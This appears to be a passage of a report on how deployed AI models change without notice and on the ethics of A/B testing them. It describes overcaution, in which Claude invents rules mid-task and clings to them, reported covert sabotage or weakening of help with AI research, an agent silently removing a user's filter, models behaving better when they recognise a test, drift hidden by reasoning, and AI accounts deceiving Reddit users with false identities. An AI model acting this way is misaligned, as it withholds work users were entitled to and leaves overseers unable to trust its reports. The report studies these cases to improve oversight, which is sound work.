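Behaviour varied in all these respects, but the researchers could not tell which part of the system was responsible. *The name is not the model* describes the clearest example, an experiment with Google's Gemini in which two routes to the model reported the same version but behaved differently. The model cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule to justify about one in ten of its refusals on one route, but never on the other. The rule was not in the prompt the experimenters had sent. The model may have invented it, or hidden software may have added it, and the experimenters had no way to find out which.

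Outsiders can more easily tell which model is being served when the provider reports changes of model as they happen. Anthropic's software passes some requests for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 and identifies the model that answered. *Permission Denied* (2026) recorded this information in 801 trials of coding agents. Opus 4.8 answered at least one request in 27.6 per cent of the trials, compared with the 20.9 per cent Anthropic had reported for the same benchmark, and it answered 29.9 per cent of all requests. Without these records, the paper would have attributed all of those answers to Fable 5.

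Contracts can also hinder outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers had terms that prohibit or could discourage independent testing. Cohere, which came second on the scorecard, forbids using its service for benchmarking. The others mostly ban using their services to build competing products, and a company might apply such a clause to a critical evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest and rules on when developers must disclose a change.

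### What the GPT-4 study of 2023 measured

Outsiders can check a model's answers for signs of an unannounced change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made the best-known early attempt in 2023, comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of their study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Many users had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the results seemed to confirm this.

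The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the test numbers were prime. The March version tended to call any number prime and the June version tended to call any number composite, so neither was good at telling primes from composites. The study also counted code as a failure if it did not run exactly as the model had written it. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which made even correct code fail.

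GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but this did not show that it had lost an ability. The distinction matters much less to a customer whose program crashed on the formatting marks than to someone checking whether a model has become less safe, because a different style of refusal can look like a loss of caution in a crude test.

Chen and colleagues checked how often one version disagreed with itself when asked the same question again. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives their figures as 2.8 and 7.0 per cent.

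### Detecting a change with a single letter

Statisticians call a comparison of answers from two dates a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts many times on two dates, measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, and estimates how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with the letter "x" as the whole prompt and one token as the answer. Some APIs return not only the chosen token but also the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest ones. The researchers collect ten responses on each date, average each token's log probability, and calculate the mean gap:

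S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

Here a₁ and b₁ are the averages for the first token on the two dates, and k is the number of tokens. Suppose "Hello" averages −0.50 in March and −0.56 in April, while "What" averages −1.20 and −1.10. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.10, so S, their average, is 0.08.

To find out whether chance could explain a gap of 0.08, the tester mixes all 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten and calculates S again. If the model hasn't changed, the dates of the responses shouldn't matter, and the random groups should often differ by as much as the original ones. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits produce a gap of 0.08 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

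This step is needed because even an unchanged model gives slightly different probabilities from one request to the next. The calculation can depend on which chips the provider uses and which other users' requests it processes at the same time. Over two weeks in August 2025, the figures for GPT-4.1 fluctuated around a steady average.

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. Model Equality Testing compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts, and the other method compares accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method measures a larger difference for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for sending every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

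| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers (25 prompts) | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra questions (100 prompts) | 0.878 | $332 |
| Token probabilities (1 prompt) | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The cheapest method was also the most sensitive. It reliably detected the change when the researchers removed about one weight in a thousand, while the method based on written answers did so only when they removed half the weights. One letter can be enough to reveal a change because fine-tuning and compression typically alter all of a model's weights, and so slightly alter its response to almost anything.

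The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints run by the host Fireworks and 11 across 71 run by Chutes. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities.

#### Prompts on the border

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from the text alone in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

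A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model's software chooses between tokens. If one token's internal score is higher than another's by d, and only these two matter, the software picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where T is the temperature. When the scores are tied, each token appears half the time. If an update then raises one score by 0.01, that token's share rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent at a temperature of 1, and a tester would need more than 600,000 answers from each version to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, the share rises to 99.995 per cent. Ten answers are then nearly enough, because if the scores were still tied, ten identical answers would occur only about once in 500 attempts.

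Most prompts don't reveal a small update, because one answer is clearly the most likely and, at a low temperature, the model gives it both before and after the change. To find border inputs, the researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. Each later check costs about a thirtieth as much as one using the next-best text-only method. The researchers tried their method on 131 endpoints offering 78 models.

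#### What these tests miss

Both methods show that something has changed, but not what changed or why. New chips, a compressed model, an edited prompt and a sabotaged checkpoint may all produce the same result, so a tester still has to run a safety test to find out whether the change affects safety.

A test that detects no change is even weaker evidence, because a one-letter prompt doesn't exercise most of the system. If OpenAI changed how it routes conversations about suicide, the answer to "x" would stay the same. The tests also often miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's software was misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests in August 2025, ten test messages would have had only about an 8 per cent chance of including a misrouted one. The tests also examine the API, while most people use a chat window that may run a different version.

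### Measuring changes in disposition

To detect a loss of safety, a test has to include prompts that bear on safety. Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But they did not calculate the smallest change their test could detect, and Kaplan found the same omission in the other studies of this kind he reviewed.

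In October 2026, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, published a method that includes this calculation. The method measures what he calls disposition, a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human control. One set of 30 questions tests whether the model declines power or resources it doesn't need, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate model classifies the answers.

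Each version answered every question twice. Nothing changed between the two runs, so the true difference is zero. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan used a 95 per cent margin of error, so about one comparison in 20 should have appeared significant by chance, and 2 of 40 did.

The smallest change the method can detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors. That was roughly 3 points for a model that almost always gave the safe answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. With only 35 harmful requests, the method could miss a change of 10 points or more in refusals.

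#### Drift that reasoning concealed

Kaplan then produced drift on purpose by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. The table shows how many percentage points the share of safe answers to the self-interest questions fell, compared with a model trained only on correct advice, and how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

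| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning | Fall without reasoning | Harmful medical answers with reasoning | Harmful medical answers without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75 per cent harmful advice seemed as safe as the one trained on none, but with reasoning off, the same model gave many more self-interested answers. The models' internal activity also changed steadily as the share of harmful advice increased, which suggests that training had changed the model and that reasoning kept the change out of its answers.

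A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide about half as much, though Kaplan is less certain of that figure. The hidden reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so the model doesn't seem to have been scheming in its reasoning while giving polite replies.

This makes changes to reasoning settings more worrying. OpenAI and Anthropic both reduced reasoning in live products in early 2026. There is no evidence that either change exposed a hidden fault of this kind, but a safety test run with long reasoning may reveal little about how the same model behaves with less. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, which outsiders can do only where the provider lets them control that setting.

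He studied two small models, and he caused the drift himself with data much worse than a provider would knowingly use. The concealment result depends on Qwen alone, because the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase. His questions also look like test questions. He found no sign that this affected the results, but any method based on a model's answers could fail if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

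### The dispute over Claude and rival projects

In late November 2026, some users accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work on AI. They had some reason for suspicion, because in June Anthropic had built safeguards into Claude Fable 5 that weakened its help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. The methods included changing the user's prompt and altering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*.

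Outsiders learned of the hidden safeguards because Anthropic described them in its own system card. The safeguards affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, so someone who sent 10,000 ordinary requests would have triggered them about three times, and would then have had to distinguish three deliberately weakened answers from ordinary mistakes. Researchers were furious, and Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic had reversed the policy by 11 June. It apologised and made the interventions visible.

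The new complaints began on 24 November, when the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models would try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes how others joined in. Jake Kozloski, the head of a dating company, said Claude had undermined features for filtering people by race and IQ. He posted what he presented as a record of Claude agreeing to add a racial filter, then removing it without saying so.

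Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied the accusation, replying to Schirano that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". He added that, while training Fable 5.2, the company had limited some AI research skills, such as writing kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. Two days later he wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and then clings to them.

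The dispute may not concern an update. Neither Pearl nor Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports a comparison of the same model before and after a particular date. The limits Arbus described date from training, so they would have been present when Fable 5.2 came out. Wright also found it unclear whether the complaints were related to the safeguards Anthropic had documented.

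Users could test part of the accusation by giving Claude the same programming task many times, describing it half the time as work on a competing language model and half the time as something unrelated. Programmers who didn't know which description Claude had received would grade the code. If the code written for the competing model scored lower by more than chance would explain, that would show that Claude helps rival projects less. To show that Anthropic had introduced the difference after release, users would also need results from the same test at an earlier date.

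Even a clear gap would not reveal its cause, because a hidden filter, a limit from training and a rule that Claude made for itself could all produce the same bad code. If Kozloski has a complete log of the agent's actions, it could prove that Claude removed his filter, but it could not show whether anyone at Anthropic intended Claude to do so.

Anthropic promises on its support page to show a notice whenever another model takes over and to label each answer with the model that wrote it. Customers can count those labels, as the researchers did with Fable 5. But the labels show only the interventions that Anthropic reports, and it is accused of making others. An independent auditor would need access to the prompts, filters and weights that Anthropic uses to serve its customers in order to check the denial.

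## Experiments on users without their consent

Anthropic's hidden safeguards angered researchers partly because nobody had told them that Claude might be giving them weaker help on purpose. A/B tests involve far more people, and companies usually don't tell them about the tests either. A university psychologist running such an experiment would normally need approval from an ethics committee, and often the consent of every participant, but a product team normally needs neither.

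### What research ethics asks for

The rules for researchers are largely a response to experiments that deceived or harmed people. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) describes one by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who wanted to measure how readily people obey authority. An investigator told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock after every wrong answer and to raise the voltage each time. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but reacted convincingly. The participants had volunteered without knowing that the experiment was testing their obedience.

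In a far worse case, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, for 40 years without treating them or telling them what they had. The outcry led to the Belmont Report of 1979, which still underlies American research ethics.

Researchers are expected to obtain informed consent. Participants must know the study's purpose, what will happen to them and what the risks are, and they must be free to refuse or leave without a penalty. A committee with no stake in the study, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, must review it beforehand. The committee checks that the risks are as low as the study allows and reasonable given what researchers may learn. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst insists that participants must know about the risks,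 even low ones.

### Why the Common Rule seldom covers product tests

The Common Rule, in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), is the main US regulation on research with human subjects. It applies to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. Many universities hold all their research to the same standard. An AI company that tests its chatbot with its own money usually doesn't have to follow the rule.

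The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. An A/B test that OpenAI runs only to choose which of two personalities to ship arguably falls outside this definition. Similarly, in medicine, a comparison of minor changes to usual care may count as quality improvement, and assigning patients at random does not necessarily make it research, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*.

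There are exceptions. Since 2002, Maryland has applied the federal standards to all research on people in the state. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, oversees clinical studies of drugs and medical devices even when a company pays for them, so a company that offered its chatbot as a treatment for depression might need an IRB's approval.

An IRB can waive consent. CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations*, a California university's copy of the older text, contains four conditions, and the current Common Rule adds one about identifiable data. A study has to meet all five:

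- It involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the study without it.
- The waiver will not harm the participants' rights or welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the researchers will tell participants more afterwards.

Minimal risk means that the expected harm is no more likely or severe than in daily life or a routine examination. In December 2023 the FDA adopted a final rule that allows similar waivers for some minimal-risk clinical studies.

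Some university research on commercial platforms needs no waiver of consent because an IRB declares it exempt. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19* used Meta's A/B testing tool to compare vaccination adverts in six countries. The researchers did not ask for consent, and the University of Texas at Austin's IRB accepted this because only Meta could see data about individuals.

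### Facebook's News Feed experiment

In January 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that collects their friends' posts. The journal PNAS published the results in June 2014. A month later its editor, Inder Verma, raised doubts about consent in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

During the week-long experiment, Facebook's software hid some posts that contained at least one positive word for one group of users. For another group, it hid some that contained at least one negative word. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden on a given visit, depending on the person's user ID. Each group had a comparison group that had a similar share of posts hidden at random. People could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

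People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly gloomier posts. The share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts lowered the share of negative words by 0.07 points and raised the share of positive words by 0.06 points. The largest of these differences was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so a fall of 0.1 points is about one fewer positive word for every five people.

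This average does not rule out a stronger effect on a few people who were already depressed. The researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. They mentioned no age limit, only that participants had to use Facebook in English.

The paper counted agreement to Facebook's data use policy, which all users accept when they join, as informed consent. Forbes reported in 2014 that Facebook had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. Two of the three authors were from Cornell University and helped design the study, but Cornell's IRB decided that the experiment fell outside the university's human research protection programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Verma confirmed that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. He still called it "a matter of concern" that the company may not have fully respected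 the principles of consent and opting out.

In October 2014, Facebook introduced a stricter internal review for research on sensitive subjects such as emotions. This was an improvement, but employees reviewing their own company's work are not independent. Facebook could have avoided the controversy by not publishing the results, so criticizing only the companies that publish gives others a reason not to.

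### Koko's AI-written support messages

Koko is an online service where people in distress receive short messages of support from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. Helpers could have the model draft a reply, then edit it or send it unchanged. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than those people had written alone, and that response times had halved. But Koko had soon withdrawn the feature, because it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

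Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that everyone had known about it while it was live. He also told Insider that the trial was exempt from informed consent rules. His claim that everyone had known is hard to reconcile with his first account, unless the helpers knew about the model and some recipients found out only later.

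The trial was also poor evidence that AI improves support. Helpers chose when to use the model, so they may have used it for easier requests, or the better helpers may have used it more often. An IRB would probably have asked about this as well as about consent. If a message comforts people only while they don't know who wrote it, the company must keep concealing the author to keep the benefit, and telling participants the truth after the trial would not solve that problem.

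### The University of Zurich's persuasion experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, then award a "delta" to a reply that succeeds. The forum forbids AI-generated comments, and the researchers ran the experiment without telling its members or moderators.

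*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that they randomly assigned each new post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models saw only the post. For a personalised one, another model first read up to 100 of the writer's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third kind, the researchers used a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. In each case the software produced 16 drafts, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament.

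| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Fine-tuned on past winners | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Written by people | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but they had randomised posts among three AI methods, not between AI and people. The human figure includes every hasty reply, while each AI reply had been picked as the best of 16. The researchers also excluded posts that their writers later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The personalised replies still did better than 99 per cent of regular members, so the weak comparison doesn't fully explain the result.

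The profiling was one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, and it taught the researchers very little. Personalised replies beat generic ones by 1.2 points, well within what chance would produce. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the profiling model, which falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

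The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9 per cent claimed a personal identity and 64.7 per cent appealed to personal experience. The researchers who ran the experiment said they had checked every comment for harmful content. But The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

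In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert of Cornell feared that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members. This method could not show how people react in a live argument, but it weakens the case that a secret experiment was necessary.

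#### An ethics committee without power

Unlike Koko, the Zurich team had consulted an ethics committee. The researchers wrote that the committee had approved the study, but the university told 404 Media that it had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's advice was not binding.

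The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the members on 26 April. At first the university defended publication because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. As the criticism grew, the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would consult online communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Swissinfo reported that the data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was also concerned about the profiling.

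### Is a test worse than an untested change?

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has defended corporate experiments against much of this criticism. Few people object when a company changes its product for everyone without asking, but if it first tests the change on half of its users, people accuse it of treating them as guinea pigs. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion". If the public rejects tests but tolerates untested changes, companies will make the same changes knowing less about their effects.

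One of her examples is Pearson Education, which showed encouraging messages to some students using its software but not others. The press criticised the experiment. Students without the messages attempted more problems, so a company that had trusted its instincts might have made the software worse for everyone.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections. In one version he had a safety checklist printed on doctors' badges, in another he put it on posters, and in a third he assigned patients at random to one of the two methods. Participants rated the appropriateness of the badges at 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, the posters at 4.35 and the experiment at 2.74.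 The pattern was similar for two approved blood pressure drugs, and healthcare workers reacted the same way as the public.

None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In the studies where the researchers analysed the comments, 18 per cent of people who judged an experiment complained about the lack of consent or notice. Fewer than 1 per cent of people who judged a single policy made that complaint, although the policy was equally untested and nobody had agreed to it either.

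#### The worst-arm explanation

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a restaurant serves guests a dessert with either milk or peanuts. If 30 per cent of guests can't have milk and another 30 per cent can't have peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30 per cent. Choosing between them at random is a problem for 60 per cent, even though nobody objects to randomness itself. A fair comparison must therefore compare each person's view of the experiment with their view of the option they like least.

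Meyer's participants had each judged only one option, so this comparison required a further assumption. Dietvorst and colleagues used new data to estimate how closely people's views of the two policies correlate, and reanalysed seven scenarios. The experiments averaged 3.48 and the less acceptable policies 3.44, practically the same. The same three researchers had already reported in *Critical Condition* that people accepted corporate experiments if they accepted every policy in them, even when the experiments involved deception or unequal outcomes.

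Meyer's published percentages fit this explanation fairly well. For consumer genetic testing, 15.5 per cent of people objected to one policy, 8.8 per cent to the other, and 21.2 per cent to the experiment, slightly less than the 24.3 per cent who objected to the policies in total. Objections to the experiment were also slightly below the sum in five of the study's other six scenarios, and almost equal to it in the sixth.

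In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment side by side. The last column shows the share who called only the experiment inappropriate.

| Scenario | Less-liked policy | Experiment | Objected only to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
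| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Retirement savings | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. This is good evidence against the claim that people who object to an experiment are only ever objecting to its worst option. On average, 44 per cent ranked the experiment last, but 37 per cent ranked it first.

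Some of the dislike may also come from how the scenarios describe the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues had objected that only the checklist experiment scenario shows a director who knows two ways to save lives and gives each patient just one. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, disputed the whole effect, based on work with two researchers from Aarhus. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes that work. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that her participants had to read long descriptions of hospitals and rate them on six dimensions, so they may have stopped paying attention. A minority of people probably do dislike experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on the wording of the scenarios.

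#### What this means for chatbots

Meyer's practical argument doesn't depend on the exact size of the effect. If a law banned A/B tests but still let companies update their chatbots at will, each update would reach everyone at once. In the earlier example of a version that doubled dangerous medical answers, a 1 per cent test avoided nearly all the harm of a full release.

However, the argument holds only if either version would be acceptable for everyone. It doesn't defend the Zurich experiment, because nobody would accept a Reddit on which every member debated with machines posing as rape victims. The argument also assumes that the test measures something users care about, but OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, for example, favoured a flattering version.

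Developers could treat tests and untested updates consistently by disclosing both. If people deserve to know about a test, they may also deserve to know about an untested update. Meyer and colleagues themselves accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before someone imposes an untested policy.

### Three tests under the waiver conditions

A company could voluntarily apply the Common Rule's conditions to its own tests. The table shows how three common kinds of test might fare.

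| Condition | Shorter answers | Warmer personality | New response to suicidal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Probably | Not for everyone | Doubtful |
| Impracticable without a waiver | Yes | Only in part | Yes, during a crisis |
| No needless identifiable data | Easy to meet | Harder over months | Hard to meet |
| Rights and welfare safe | Yes | Not for dependent users | Only with strong safeguards |
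| Information afterwards | Public note | Notice to participants | Careful notice, with support |

**Answer length.** A slightly shorter answer is no riskier than much of what people read every day. Asking for consent would give the company a sample of volunteers who were watching the length of every answer, which could distort the result. The company needs only totals for each version, and it can report the test in its release notes. An IRB would probably grant the waiver. But the o4-mini snapshot that raised content flags was also meant to change only the length of responses, so the reviewers should look at how the new version behaves in tests as well as what its makers intended.

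If an update gave a model a warmer personality, most people would notice little more than a friendlier tone. But a lonely user might come to depend on it, and a user with delusions might find them confirmed. The company can also learn a lot from tests that users have agreed to join. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery all knew they were in a study, and OpenAI's proposed alpha phase would also rely on volunteers.

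A sensible plan would be to start with volunteers and measure emotional dependence as well as satisfaction. If that went well, a short test without individual consent might be defensible, provided the company left out minors and people who had recently shown signs of distress. The company should get consent for a test that lasts months, because the harm it is most likely to cause develops over that long a period.

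Suppose a company tests a new response to suicidal users. The current version gives the number of a crisis line and ends the conversation, while the new one gives the number and keeps talking. The worse response could lead to deaths, so on an ordinary reading the test poses more than minimal risk. The counterargument is that every user in a crisis gets one of the two responses anyway, so choosing at random may add no risk if experts don't know which is better. Doctors and regulators had the same dispute over a trial that compared two accepted ranges of oxygen for premature babies.

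Even a small test would include many vulnerable people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, and a test on 1 per cent of users would include about 12,000 of them each week.

The company can hardly show a consent form to someone in the middle of a crisis. Emergency medicine has the same problem with unconscious patients. For emergency studies without consent, the FDA requires researchers to consult the affected community beforehand, publish the plan and results, and have an independent committee monitor the data. An AI company could follow the same steps, consulting clinicians and people who have survived a suicidal crisis, and run the test only if both groups found both versions acceptable.

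If evidence from replayed conversations already strongly favours the new response, the company no longer has a good reason to keep some people on the old one for comparison. It should release the improvement in quick stages. It should also explain any live test in advance. OpenAI explained its September 2025 routing test only after users objected.

### What a user can agree to, refuse and learn later

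#### Terms of service

Facebook's defence relied on a document that users accept before they know of any particular experiment. Users can learn from it that the company runs tests, but not what the tests are for or what the risks might be, and they can refuse only by giving up the whole service. Accepting it is therefore not informed consent. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* observes that people in A/B tests on social media rarely know about them. It recommends that health researchers who study sensitive topics use their own website, where they can ask for consent or explain the study afterwards.

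The company would be more honest if it used a separate question at sign-up to ask people whether it may test unreleased versions on them, and let them change their answer at any time. Those who refused would differ from those who agreed, so the results might not apply to everyone, but the comparison between the two versions would still be fair among participants.

A person who opts out of testing a warmer personality will still get it if the company releases it after the test, because chatbot users generally can't stay on an old version. ChatGPT's setting that keeps conversations out of training doesn't affect which version a person receives.

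#### Minors and vulnerable people

US rules for research on children generally require a parent's permission and, where possible, the child's agreement. Chatbot companies often don't know which users are children. OpenAI could use its existing age estimates to exclude probable minors from experiments, but the estimates would miss some minors.

Excluding teenagers from tests also has a drawback, because they will get the winning version without anyone having measured how it affects people their age. Excluding adults who are lonely, psychotic or suicidal raises the same problem. The company can leave them out of early tests and then monitor them more closely than other users during the rollout. But to do that, it has to infer from private conversations who is vulnerable, which many people would find more intrusive than the test itself.

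#### Debriefing and stopping

Researchers who conceal something from participants usually explain it afterwards. A chatbot company could do this with a message in the app that gives the dates of the test, the difference between the versions and the result. A public note would be enough for a test of answer length. If a test made the chatbot more flattering for some users, the company should tell those users individually, because they may want to reconsider advice they received. Telling users can also do harm, since someone who felt that a conversation had helped them through a terrible night might be upset to learn that the response came from a version assigned at random.

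A stopping rule protects participants only if someone is willing to use it. In drug trials, the decision often belongs to a committee that can see results hidden from the company's own staff. A chatbot company could appoint such a committee for its riskiest tests, but doing so for hundreds of minor ones would be impractical. Most of those would have to rely on an automatic rule that ends the test when content flags or complaints exceed a set limit.

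### Proposed and existing rules on consent

In the United States, the main proposal for regulating experiments on users is the DETOUR Act (Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction), which Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first introduced in 2019. It would bar online services with more than 100 million users from dividing people into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without their informed consent. Accepting a general service agreement would not count as consent. Companies would also need an independent review board and would have to tell users at least every 90 days about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales.

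The senators reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023. Congress passed none of these versions, and the last expired in January 2025.

Under the disclosure rule, ChatGPT users would have learned much more than they do now. The consent rule has the flaw Meyer describes. A company would need permission to give half of its users a warmer chatbot and study their reactions, but not to give it to all of them without studying the effects. An exception for low-risk tests, like the Common Rule's waiver, would remove much of this problem, as would a duty to test risky changes before a full release.

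The European Union's AI Act has a narrow consent rule. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or grades exams, when a company tests them in real conditions before putting them on the market. The company must submit a plan to the authorities and obtain informed consent from participants, with a limited exception for law enforcement. It must tell them the test's purpose, conditions and expected length. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months, with one possible extension of up to six more.

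This rule does not cover an ordinary A/B test of ChatGPT, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system under the Act and is already on the market. A company can therefore try a new chatbot personality on millions of people without asking them, although testing a new hiring assistant in Europe may require written consent from a few hundred applicants.

### What AI companies tell users now

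OpenAI and Anthropic state in their privacy policies that they use personal data for research and to improve their services, among other purposes. Users can learn from this that experiments may happen, but not whether they are in one. ChatGPT sometimes displays two answers side by side and asks which is better, so those users can see that OpenAI is comparing something. In an ordinary A/B test, each user sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with.

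More specific information tends to come out afterwards, often because something has gone wrong, as with OpenAI's test of GPT-4o and its experiments with thinking time.

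## What laws and company policies require when a model changes

A few laws require AI companies to publish safety information when they release a changed model, even if nothing has gone wrong. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The European Union has its own rules on updates, and the largest developers have written policies on when they will retest a model. Most of these rules deal with changes to the model itself, and it is often unclear whether they cover the prompts, settings and routing around it.

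A hypothetical case helps to compare these requirements. Without changing the model's weights, a provider adds a sentence to its chatbot's system prompt telling the model to assume that people have good reasons for their questions. The model now refuses 2 per cent of harmless chemistry questions instead of 8 per cent. But it also refuses 96 per cent of requests for help with a chemical weapon instead of 99 per cent, so four times as many of those requests get an answer.

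### Three state laws with the same trigger

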